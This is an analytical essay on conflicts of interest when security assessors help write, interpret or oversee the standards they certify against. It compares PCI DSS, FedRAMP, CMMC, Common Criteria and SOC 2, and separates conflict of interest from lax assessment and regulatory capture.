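# Conflicts of interest when assessors help write the standards they certify against

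## Who writes, pays for, performs and oversees a security certification

A security certification is a formal statement, made by someone other than the seller or the buyer, that a product, computer system or organisation meets a written set of security requirements. Card companies, governments and large customers ask for one before handing over card numbers, official data or contracts. Private firms do most of the examining, and in most programmes the company being examined chooses and pays the firm. Many of these firms also sell advice on how to pass or help write the requirements, and this overlap creates conflicts of interest.

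A small factory that makes aircraft parts for the US Defense Department may hold technical drawings that are not secret but that the government does not want rivals to see. Such material is called controlled unclassified information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote the standard for protecting it, Special Publication 800-171. The Defense Department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to get proof that its suppliers meet that standard. This makes the department the scheme owner, the body that runs a certification programme and decides which standard, assessors and procedures it accepts. Under *§ 170.6 CMMC PMO* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the office of the department's chief information officer sets the requirements for assessment, accreditation and training and writes the guidance.

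The factory then hires an assessor, the firm that examines a client against the standard. Under eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, the assessor sends a team of at least two certified people, has a certified colleague from outside the team check the work, files the report in a Defense Department database and issues the certificate itself. A factory that disputes the result appeals first to the same assessor. Either the factory or the assessor can then take the dispute to the accreditation body, the organisation that checks whether assessors are competent and impartial. Its decision is final, and eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* allows CMMC only one such body at a time. A contracting officer then sees a valid certificate on file and awards the contract. The officer and the larger manufacturer that sends the factory its drawings are both relying parties,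 meaning they trust a certificate without having paid for it.

### Why buyers want a third party's word

Security certification exists because buyers cannot see how secure a product is. Two cloud services can look identical even if one leaves its customers' files open to anyone who guesses a web address. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what can happen in such a market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer a price that reflects the average quality. Sellers of good cars find that price too low and leave, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Security may well be a harder case, because the owner of a bad car usually finds out within months, while a company may never learn that a supplier lost its data.

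A trusted third party can break the spiral by examining every seller and certifying only the secure ones. The certificate helps buyers only to the extent that insecure sellers would fail to get one.

Before CMMC, the Defense Department relied mostly on bidders' own declarations that they met SP 800-171, though its assessors checked in some instances (Federal Register, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2024).

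Certification also saves repeated work. Without it, a cloud provider with fifty government customers could face fifty examinations of the same system, whereas one certification assessment is supposed to serve every agency. The White House budget office made this point in memorandum M-24-15, available on the website of FedRAMP, the federal programme for certifying cloud services.

### Four schemes

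The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa make up the committee that sets the Council's policy, according to PCI SSC's *PCI Security Standards Council At-a-Glance* (2021). Other companies comment on drafts, and 64 member organisations sit on a Board of Advisors that gives further input, according to PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Council also approves the assessors, called Qualified Security Assessors (QSAs), but it does not enforce the standard. The card brands decide who must prove compliance and how (PCI SSC, 2013), and they enforce the rules together with acquiring banks, which handle card payments for merchants. Some merchants may fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.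 Others hire a QSA, agree a fee with it, and obtain a Report on Compliance, which goes to the brand or the bank but not to the Council.

The Council interprets its standard largely through published answers to questions. On 31 August 2026 it changed its answer on whether the conditions for using the short questionnaire can also narrow a full assessment. It had previously told merchants to settle this with their QSAs. According to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*, many merchants had relied on the earlier answer to reduce the number of requirements that applied to them. These answers can therefore affect what a merchant pays as much as the text of the standard does.

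FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers cloud services that US federal agencies use. A board of federal officials sets its requirements, in line with NIST's standards. The cloud provider hires the assessor so that the provider, not the taxpayer, bears the cost of the initial assessment, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*. The assessor checks whether the provider implemented what it documented, which FedRAMP calls verification, and whether the result does what the provider intended, which it calls validation. Once a service holds a certification, agencies must presume that the assessment behind it is adequate. Under M-24-15, an agency can set that presumption aside if it has a demonstrable need for more security or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient". Each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service.

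Under the regulations as they stood in July 2026, CMMC sorts defence contractors into three levels by how sensitive the information they hold is. Contractors at Level 1 assess themselves. Level 2 follows SP 800-171, and the contract determines whether contractors can assess themselves or must hire a private assessor, called a CMMC third-party assessment organisation (C3PAO). Government assessors handle Level 3. Many contractors would have needed a C3PAO's certificate from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended that requirement in July, as Alspach reported in *CMMC* (2026). The department's research suggested that the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). During the pause, the department relies on self-assessments and government-led evaluations, SC Media's *Pentagon weighs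 CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The Common Criteria, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408, cover products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor lists its security claims for the product in a document called a security target. The vendor often takes these claims from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, which government agencies, vendors and laboratories may have drafted together. A private laboratory tests the product against the security target using a common method. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, a long-disputed arrangement. A national certification body supervises the evaluation, reviews the laboratory's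 report and issues the certificate. In most countries this body is a government agency, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates up to an agreed depth of testing, so a buyer in one country may depend on a laboratory and an agency in another.

| | PCI DSS | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
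| Writes the standard | PCI SSC, under the six card brands | NIST (security controls); FedRAMP and its board (programme requirements) | NIST (SP 800-171); Defense Department (programme rules) | Participating governments; joint technical groups for many protection profiles |
| Interprets it | PCI SSC in guidance; the QSA in each case | FedRAMP; the sponsoring agency on the older route; the assessor in each case | Defense Department, with suggestions from the accreditation body; the C3PAO in each case | National certification bodies and technical groups; the laboratory in each case |
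| Chooses and pays the assessor | Merchant or service provider | Cloud provider | Contractor | Vendor |
| Issues the certificate | The QSA signs a Report on Compliance, and the brand or bank decides whether to accept it | FedRAMP | The C3PAO | National certification body |
| Can discipline the assessor | PCI SSC | FedRAMP and its accreditation body | Accreditation body, which reports to the Defense Department | National certification body and the laboratory's accreditation body |

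### Accreditation and the duty of impartiality

A relying party that has never heard of an assessor has little reason to trust it more than the seller. The usual remedy is accreditation. An accreditation body examines the assessor's staff, methods and independence, repeats the examination periodically, and can withdraw its approval.

Under the rules FedRAMP (2026) put into force in July, an assessor must hold accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body. The assessor must pass a surveillance assessment every year and a full reassessment at least every two years, with 75 days to correct any problems A2LA finds. It must also complete at least two assessments every two years. FedRAMP removes an assessor from its list as soon as A2LA gives notice that the accreditation has lapsed, and a firm whose recognition has been revoked twice cannot regain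 it.

CMMC adds government checks to private ones. The Defense Department's own assessors examine each C3PAO's security, and the accreditation body must tell the department within 72 hours of opening a misconduct investigation. The payment card industry has no separate accreditation body for QSAs. Under PCI SSC's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021), the Council itself approves the firms, requalifies them each year, audits them and can revoke their status.

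Elsewhere, most rules on impartiality come from standards that two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish jointly. Impartiality in these standards means objectivity, which requires that an organisation either has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they do not affect its work. Five of these standards matter for security certification, and they differ in how much they forbid.

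- ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditation bodies. An accreditation body may not carry out the kind of assessment that it accredits others to perform, and it may not sell consultancy. CMMC's accreditation body has 24 months from the Defense Department's approval to comply in full and to pass a review by its peers abroad.
- ISO/IEC 17020 governs inspection bodies, the category into which FedRAMP and CMMC put their assessors. The 2012 edition, which the CMMC regulations adopt, recognises three degrees of independence. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the things it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A Type C body may belong to an organisation that designs or supplies such things, provided that it keeps those duties apart from inspection.
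- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs firms that certify management systems, for instance against ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security. It states plainly that the certifier's income comes from the client and that this is a potential threat to impartiality. The certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems, and the people who decide on the certificate may not be the ones who did the audit.
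- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing laboratories, including those that evaluate products under the Common Criteria. A laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its results. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces each one, but the standard contains no general ban on consultancy.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products. Such a body may not design, make, install or distribute the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. It needs a standing arrangement through which outside interests, with none of them dominant, can watch over its impartiality, and someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision.

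None of the five stops the assessed company from choosing and paying its assessor. They treat the fee as a risk for the assessor to manage, and the accreditation body judges whether the assessor has done so.

### FedRAMP's new terms

For most of its history, FedRAMP called its assessors third-party assessment organisations, or 3PAOs. The rules it launched in June 2026 call them independent assessment services. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the change to the law. The 2011 memorandum that created the programme required a system of "independent, third-party assessments", and the assessors' original name came from that wording. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, and M-24-15 later replaced the 2011 memorandum.

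The key provision is section 3611 of the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which FedRAMP reprints. It lets the head of the General Services Administration, which houses the programme, decide whether FedRAMP may use outside assessors to examine the security material that providers supply and vouch for its quality. FedRAMP concludes that under the law it should now do the assessing itself, with private firms as permitted help. That is its own reading of a permissive clause, though M-24-15 supports it by describing one kind of authorisation as a finding that FedRAMP has itself assessed the service. Even so, the Act still defines an independent assessment service as a third-party organisation, and the cloud provider still hires it.

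The assessor's role depends on how the service is certified. When an agency sponsors the service under the older process, its officials still usually rely on the assessor for a complete recommendation. When FedRAMP certifies the service directly, the assessor makes no overall recommendation, according to the edition of FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* written for assessors. The assessor gives its findings to the provider, which keeps them in its own record of security decisions. The assessor must then check that the provider has not changed their meaning. FedRAMP conducts the official assessment after that and expects the assessor to take part and explain its concerns. It also tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", requirements that appear nowhere on its website, which leaves them less room to fill gaps in the standard with their own customs.

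FedRAMP replaced the word "authorization" with "certification" at the same time. The Act already defined a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service had completed the programme's process, but many people took the old word to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk of using the service. FedRAMP says in the cloud provider edition of *What's Changing in 2026* that it wanted to end that confusion. Classes A to D replace the old low, moderate and high impact levels for the same purpose. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The provisions of the statute behind them lapse five years after 23 December 2022 unless Congress renews them, according to govinfo, the government's publishing service.

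## Conflict of interest, lax assessment and capture told apart

Conflict of interest, lax assessment and capture are separate charges. An assessor has a conflict of interest when it has a reason to go easy on its client. The assessment is lax if the assessor does go easy, and capture means that the industry had already shaped the rules in its favor. Critics tend to make all three charges together when thieves steal data from a company that holds a security certificate.

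### A conflict of interest is a situation

The usual vocabulary comes from medicine, where the political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A professional has a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and secondary interests, such as financial gain. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes a definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one.

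A committee of the US National Academies later built on Thompson's work and described conflicts of interest in terms of risk. According to its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, and identifying one is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. In certification, an assessor's primary interest is an accurate verdict that relying parties can use. Its secondary interests include the fee, the next contract and its standing in the trade, and most of these are legitimate. The assessor has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest could improperly influence its professional duty.

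The National Academies argue that outsiders can rarely infer motives from a long series of small judgments, that many decisions are close calls, and that people competent to judge the result may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This is their answer to people accused of a conflict, who often say critics should look at their actual decisions. The argument seems at least as strong for security, where a flaw that an assessor let pass may go unnoticed for years.

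In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, the philosopher Michael Davis emphasises that a conflict of interest makes judgment less reliable. He discusses an engineer whose university wants her on a committee that hands out research money, although she is applying for some of it herself. She might mark down her rivals without noticing, or try so hard to be fair that she marks them too kindly. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis tells her. A conflicted assessor may therefore be too harsh or too lenient, although the financial incentive is usually towards leniency when the client can take its business elsewhere.

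Davis would let a professional accept some conflicts if the employer or client knows the risks and consents. That remedy works badly in certification, because the client is the company being assessed and may welcome a lenient assessor. The risk falls on the people who rely on the certificate, and usually nobody asks for their consent.

A scheme owner also can't remove conflicts of interest altogether by changing how assessors are paid, only choose which conflict they face. *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004) quotes the ethicist Michael Bayles, who argued that every method of paying professionals sets their income or leisure against the client's good. Professionals who charge for each service have a reason to provide too many, and those on a flat fee or salary have a reason to provide too few. Similarly, an assessor on a daily rate gains by finding more to check,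 while one on a fixed price gains by finishing early.

### Four conflicts in certification

Nearly every firm that sells assessments stands to gain or lose money from what the standard says, since a longer standard usually takes longer to check. This financial interest becomes a conflict of interest when the firm is also responsible for the text, for instance as a member of the committee that drafts or interprets it.

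The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) shows how a company can use a seat on a standards committee against a competitor. Hydrolevel sold a safety device for boilers and had won a customer from McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the relevant part of its boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and their company then wrote to the society to ask whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's met the code. The chairman drafted a reply that in effect declared the device unsafe. The society sent it on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law. The vice-president worked for a manufacturer,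 not an assessor, but an assessor with a seat on such a committee would have the same opportunity to influence how a code is interpreted without changing its text.

Self-review means assessing work that one's own firm designed, advised on or supplied. A consultant who writes a company's security plan in March and audits it in September has to be willing to find fault with their own work. The pressure not to do so is partly commercial, because the client might ask for its money back after a bad finding, and partly a matter of pride, which would remain even if the advice had been free.

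Under the client-pays model, the assessed party chooses and pays its assessor. The choice probably matters more than the payment. If a scheme owner assigned assessors at random and billed the client, an assessor would have much less to lose by being strict.

Overseers can have conflicts of interest too. In overseer dependence, a scheme owner or accreditation body relies on the firms it supervises for fees, staff or technical knowledge, so it loses some of that support whenever it removes one of them.

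Accountants classify these problems differently. The auditing standards of the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, separate a self-interest threat, which covers any financial or other interest, from a self-review threat. Proposed standards described in the Journal of Accountancy also list familiarity, meaning that an auditor grows too close to the subject of the audit over time. Both the client's fee and a stake in the standard's text would count as self-interest on these lists. In certification they need separate names because they need separate remedies. If a government chose and paid the assessors, they would no longer depend on clients for work, but they would still profit from a longer standard.

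### Lax assessment

An assessment is lax when it passes something that a competent, impartial application of the standard would fail. Davis's account of how engineers fall short gives two causes. An engineer may lack competence, because they don't know what the profession expects, or independence, because they are subject to pressures or loyalties that make a competent person less likely to do the job properly. An assessor who never learned how to test a firewall may well produce the same report as one who ignores its faults to keep the client.

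Whether an assessment was lax depends on what the standard required on the day of the assessment. A later break-in therefore proves little by itself, since the client may have changed its systems since then or the thieves may have used a weakness that the standard does not cover. Passing a client on a point where competent assessors honestly disagree is not lax.

### Capture

Capture concerns the rules and their oversight, and one bad verdict is usually not enough to show it. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. His paper *The theory of economic regulation* gives the example of the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it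 served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where railways carried freight over longer distances, on which lorries were less of a threat to them.

Stigler also treated occupational licensing as a barrier that keeps newcomers out and raises incomes. Certification is similar, since a certificate that companies need creates steady work for whoever may issue it. Stigler's figures on when states began to license each occupation gave his theory only mixed support. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in his article. A later essay on ProMarket calls his words "as a rule" an overclaim.

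Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the way Stigler and his followers reasoned from a rule's effects to its purpose. Nearly every rule leaves someone better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They reserve the word for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should then do the following:

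- give an account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning clear enough for evidence or argument to defeat it;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, acted on that intention, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the result.

Neither a motive to influence a regulator nor a benefit from its decisions is enough to establish capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law under which a federal commission supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission would take the railroads' view more and more as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They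 admit that their standard may miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms the more common mistake. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives them some support. It found that interest groups were more inclined to call a process captured when they had not got their way.

In certification, capture means the steady bending of a standard or its oversight towards an industry's interests and away from those of the relying parties. The industry may be the companies under assessment, which often want fewer requirements, or the assessors, who may want more. Carpenter and Moss allow for both, distinguishing "corrosive" capture, which weakens rules or enforcement, from the older worry that established firms use regulation to shut out rivals. They also accept that interests other than the regulated industry can be responsible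 for capture.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public is still better off with the rules than without them, while under strong capture it would be better off scrapping or replacing them. A standard that assessors have padded may therefore still be worth keeping. Influence can even improve the rules. In the formal model of *Regulatory capture and quality*, an industry may supply more information when it has a chance to sway the policy-maker, so making the policy-maker immune to influence is not generally best. This result is theoretical, but it fits a field in which assessors often know better than anyone which requirements work.

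### Four hard cases

Suppose an assessor of complete integrity drafted the manual of tests that she now uses on paying clients. She has a standard-writing interest, because the manual decides how much work her firm can sell, and her drafting role turns that interest into a conflict. Some philosophers would disagree. *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* defends a definition under which a conflict exists only if the person has difficulty doing her duty, so someone who felt no pull at all would have only an apparent conflict. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, still calls a clear definition elusive. The National Academies' version is more useful for certification, because a relying party cannot see what the assessor feels, and she may not recognize it herself. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion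 of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgments, including those they made in private. The case would involve self-review only if someone asked her to assess the manual itself or a system she helped to build. Nothing in it suggests lax assessment or capture.

A strict assessor may apply a standard that requires needless work. The assessment is not lax, since the assessor fails everything that falls short of the standard. If the client hired the assessor, the client-pays conflict is present but has evidently not softened the verdict. The assessor also profits from every unnecessary requirement, and has a conflict over the text if it helped to write or interpret it. Whether this is capture depends on how the requirements got there. Assessors may have pressed for them year after year, knowing that they raised prices without helping relying parties,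 or a cautious committee may have kept old rules that nobody had time to review. The assessors' invoices would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI developer still has a conflict of interest if it can test the developer's models only when the developer grants access. The National Academies count professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests. They explain that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it necessarily corrupts more. An evaluator that needs access to publish, attract donors or stay relevant has something to lose by writing a harsh report. The client-pays model does not strictly apply because there is no fee, but the developer still decides which evaluators return, and that power is probably the most important part of the model. The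 assessment is lax if the evaluator passes a requirement it had no means of checking, but not if it states plainly what it could not test. Where no standard sets a pass mark, there is no basis for calling an assessment lax. Calling the arrangement capture would require evidence that developers had used their control of access to bend the rules or the oversight of testing.

Finally, an honest laboratory may apply a bad standard. Suppose a vendor's security target for a firewall leaves out the feature most buyers rely on, and the laboratory tests everything else carefully. Buyers may be badly misled, but the assessment is not lax. If the vendor chose and paid the laboratory, the laboratory has a conflict of interest, but that conflict did not cause the harm. The omission would be a sign of corrosive capture if vendors had repeatedly worked to keep the feature out of the requirements. It could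 also come from ignorance or a rushed draft, and replacing the laboratory would not change the result.

### What would prove each

Contracts, invoices, ownership records and committee lists can show that a conflict of interest exists, because they record who pays whom and who holds which role. Nobody has to prove a bad motive or a bad result. Whether the conflict is serious enough to forbid is still a matter of judgment.

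The best evidence of lax assessment is a back-check, in which a competent and independent assessor repeats part of the work against the same edition of the standard, either before the system changes or from records made at the time. A pattern of discrepancies across many clients is stronger evidence than a single discrepancy, which may be an honest difference of opinion. Even a clear pattern does not show that money was the cause, because poor training or short deadlines can also produce it. An investigator who blames the client-pays model needs to compare these assessors with similar ones chosen or paid by someone other than the client.

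Capture is by far the hardest of the three to prove. Carpenter suggested on ProMarket that researchers might use the intent of the statute as the measure of the public interest. This would suit FedRAMP better than a private scheme such as PCI DSS, where an investigator would have to argue from the scheme's stated purpose and the needs of relying parties. Drafts, comments and successive interpretations can show a shift, and minutes or correspondence can show who worked for it. The investigator must then estimate what the rules would have been without that effort. Engstrom (2013) also stresses this "counterfactual" difficulty. Cary Coglianese observes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that influence, unlike lobbying, is not visible. Laziness, shortsightedness or incompetence can also produce rules that favour an industry. In the boiler case, the vice-president's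 part in the letter is good evidence of intent and action, but a single reply does not show the repeated bending that Carpenter and Moss require.

Lax assessment most resembles capture when an overseer knows that assessors are passing clients who should fail and lets it continue for years. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers how rules are applied and enforced, so capture is possible even when the standard is sound. An investigator would still need evidence that the industry had worked to keep the overseer passive, because an understaffed overseer might be just as passive.

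## Assessors who help write the standard

Assessors can influence a standard by drafting it, advising its drafters, interpreting it once it is in force, or commenting on a draft as any member of the public may. Drafting usually gives the most control and commenting the least. Interpretation is harder to rank because a single answer to a question about the standard can change what thousands of companies must do, even though nobody has amended the text.

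### Drafting

Accountants have more control over their security standard than QSAs, FedRAMP's assessors or C3PAOs have over theirs. Companies that keep other firms' data, such as payroll services and cloud hosts, often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over that data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's US association, writes the criteria. In *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services*, Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues (2025) point out that only certified public accountants (CPAs) can prepare the reports, and that a SOC 2 report is not strictly a certification, although many companies advertise it as one.

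The AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee sets the criteria after publishing a draft for comment. According to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the institute's own professional standards treat criteria from such a committee as suitable "by definition". An accountant who uses them presumably need not show separately that they are a fair measure.

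The people who have led this work also earned their living from SOC reports. Chris Halterman chaired the AICPA task force that developed SOC 2 and revised the criteria from 2008 to 2024. Until he retired in June 2024, he also ran the accounting firm EY's worldwide SOC reporting practice and was responsible for its market initiatives and methods. By February 2025 the task force's chair was Sean Linton, an audit partner at EisnerAmper who specialises in SOC examinations. He also reviews other firms' SOC work for the AICPA's peer review programme. Boritz and colleagues give these details in their introduction to a conference panel, and nothing in them suggests that either man misused his position. The profession is open about the commercial side. The parent committee's mission is to help the profession serve the public interest by anticipating market demand for assurance and advice, according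 to CPA Practice Advisor's *Grant Thornton’s Jim Burton to Lead AICPA’s Assurance Services Executive Committee* (2018).

In 2002, Congress moved the power to write standards for audits of listed companies from the AICPA to a public board, but the accounting profession still writes the SOC 2 criteria.

Common Criteria laboratories work with vendors and government bodies in international technical communities, which write many of the protection profiles and the instructions for testing products against them. A working group under the joint ISO and IEC committee on information security is responsible for ISO/IEC 15408, the Common Criteria standard. National standards bodies appoint the group's experts, some of whom work for laboratories, but the national bodies vote on the text.

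In CMMC, volunteers worked on definitions, since NIST had already written the security requirements. Regan Edens, a founding director of the accreditation body, led its Standards Working Group. According to FedScoop's *CMMC Accreditation Body board member Edens resigns*, Edens's work there included the programme's definition of controlled unclassified information. That definition matters commercially because it helps determine which contractors need a certificate and how much of their network an assessor must examine. But federal regulations already defined the term, so the group had limited room to broaden it.

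Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that Edens had founded a consultancy in the same field, DTC Global, in 2019. He recommended a product from the encryption company PreVeil, which he described as a partner of DTC Global, in an interview that PreVeil published. The interview originally mentioned his standards post. Edens called that an honest mistake and said that the accreditation body's policy did not prohibit such mentions. PreVeil had promoted a webinar in the same way in February, and the body's chairman said that this earlier promotion fell short of its ethical standards. Edens later resigned and declined to comment. FedScoop gave no reason for the resignation, but noted that the body was replacing volunteers with paid staff. Edens's known stake was in consulting, not assessment, and neither outlet reported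 that it had affected a definition.

### Advice, interpretation and comment

PCI assessors have direct access to the leaders of the PCI Security Standards Council through the Global Executive Assessor Roundtable, which the Council set up in 2018. According to the Council's *Global Executive Assessor Roundtable*, up to 35 companies send senior executives to quarterly meetings for two-year terms. Companies nominate themselves, and the Council's Executive Committee chooses among them. A candidate must have been an active assessor for seven years, take part in at least three of the Council's assessor programmes and do business in at least three regions, which rules out a small assessor company that works in one country. Integrity360, which has held a seat in every term so far, reports that 33 of the 421 assessor companies are members this term.

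It is less clear how far the roundtable affects PCI DSS itself. The roundtable focuses mainly on the training and qualification of assessors. When ControlCase (2020) announced that it had won a seat, it quoted the Council's executive director as saying that members' views "influence and shape the development of PCI Security Standards and programs". In a similar announcement, the PCI Security Standards Council (2022) linked the need for active members to the release of PCI DSS version 4.0. These press releases are weak evidence, since the Council and the new member both want the seat to sound important. In the latest one, the PCI Security Standards Council (2026) discusses assessors' skills and training but makes no claim about the standard's text.

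Congress guaranteed FedRAMP's independent assessors only one seat on the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee. The statute, as reprinted by FedRAMP, limits the committee to 15 members and reserves at least five seats for cloud businesses. When GSA, the agency that houses FedRAMP, named the first members, it listed nine federal officials and gave the assessors' seat to Marci Womack of Schellman, a firm that also sits on the PCI roundtable. The committee can only recommend changes. Cloud companies, which pay for the assessments, have far more seats than assessors, and the statute requires the committee to look for ways to reduce those companies' costs.

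The best-documented case of assessors influencing a rule involves the rules for assessors themselves. At a strategy session in fiscal year 2024, FedRAMP complained to its assessors that some of their work was poorly documented and some of their testing was inaccurate or incomplete, which led to repeated resubmissions. The assessors complained about the cost of training junior staff. FedRAMP and A2LA, the accreditation body, then proposed changes in RFC-0002. Junior assessors would no longer need any professional certification, and required training would fall from 32 hours a year to 24. In return, firms would have to spend at least six hours of training on each of four subjects where FedRAMP had often found mistakes. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission, would have to pass a new practical exam.

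FedRAMP cited the assessors' own statements as its reason for most of these changes. The proposal responded to complaints about poor work by requiring less training, but 24 hours on known weak spots could well be more useful than 32 hours on topics the firm chooses, and the examination is a meaningful addition. The proposal did not change the security requirements for cloud providers.

Assessors interpret a standard every time they apply it, and their usual interpretations can become rules in practice. FedRAMP recently told its assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", which suggests that some had been doing so. The PCI Council's earlier answer about its short questionnaire also let interpretations become rules, because it left the matter to firms with fees at stake.

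Anyone can comment, including assessors who dislike what their colleagues have drafted. When the AICPA published an early version of its criteria, the New York State Society of CPAs replied that two rival standards offered "significantly better principles and criteria". Overseers also comment. The Cyber AB, CMMC's accreditation body, told the Defense Department in its *Response to the DoW’s Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* that the scheme needed reform but was working as designed, and pointed to about 2,000 contractors that had already hired C3PAOs and passed.

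### The argument against assessors as authors

The case against giving assessors these roles runs roughly as follows:

1. Assessors earn more under some versions of a standard than under others.
2. They have enough influence to move the text, or its interpretation, towards the versions that pay them more.
3. Committee procedure does not cancel that influence.
4. Relying parties therefore get a worse standard than they would have had without the assessors.

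The conclusion depends on the further assumption that whatever pays assessors harms relying parties, which is often false. For example, a new requirement to test whether a company can restore its backups may earn the assessor another day's fee and also save a customer's data.

### What assessors stand to gain

Assessors can gain work by adding requirements to a standard, but only if clients cannot leave. Merchants that take cards have to follow PCI DSS, so an added requirement probably means added fees for assessors. A cloud company that finds SOC 2 too expensive may be able to offer its customers an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead. Even a government mandate can be suspended, as the Defense Department did with its requirement for certificates from CMMC assessors. An assessor who thinks beyond the next contract might therefore prefer a lighter standard that more companies can afford. KPMG,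 whose accountants carry out SOC examinations, has advertised a webcast on forthcoming changes to the AICPA's criteria. It expects the changes to streamline the criteria and also cover newer technology such as AI, which could cut work in some places and add it in others.

An assessor working for a fixed price also has reason to prefer requirements that are easy to check. Reading a company's password policy takes less time and skill than trying to get past its passwords. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, complain that security certifications too often check whether developers followed a process. The Orange Book, an older American scheme, required rigorous penetration testing at its higher levels, but the Common Criteria let the writer of a protection profile emphasise process instead. Anderson and Fuloria blame vendors, who would rather choose what gets tested. A laboratory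 that wanted to finish quickly would have the same preference, so an assessor acting on this interest would make the standard easier to meet rather than more burdensome.

An assessor could also write its own tools into the requirements. Edens's praise for PreVeil is the closest example in these schemes, but it was a sales recommendation that no CMMC contractor had to follow.

Barriers to rivals are better documented. A security company with excellent engineers cannot issue a SOC 2 report unless it is a CPA firm or works through one. Firms on the PCI roundtable have at least seven years in the business and advise on the qualifications newcomers will need, so they could favour requirements they already meet. FedRAMP's assessors, by contrast, asked for junior staff to need fewer certificates. That would make hiring cheaper for them, but presumably for new competitors as well.

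Assessors therefore do have a financial interest in the text, but that doesn't predict which changes they will favor. Their influence also varies widely. They lead the drafting in SOC 2, while in PCI and FedRAMP they advise people who can ignore them, and the published record rarely shows whether their advice was followed.

### Balance, public comment and recusal

The best-known American rules on committee procedure are the Essential Requirements of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write voluntary standards. Each organisation sorts the members of its voting committee by interest. The basic categories are producers, users and people with a general interest, and a committee can add others, such as testing laboratories. Usually, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on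 any other committee. The organisation must also publish its drafts for comment, consider written objections and hear appeals.

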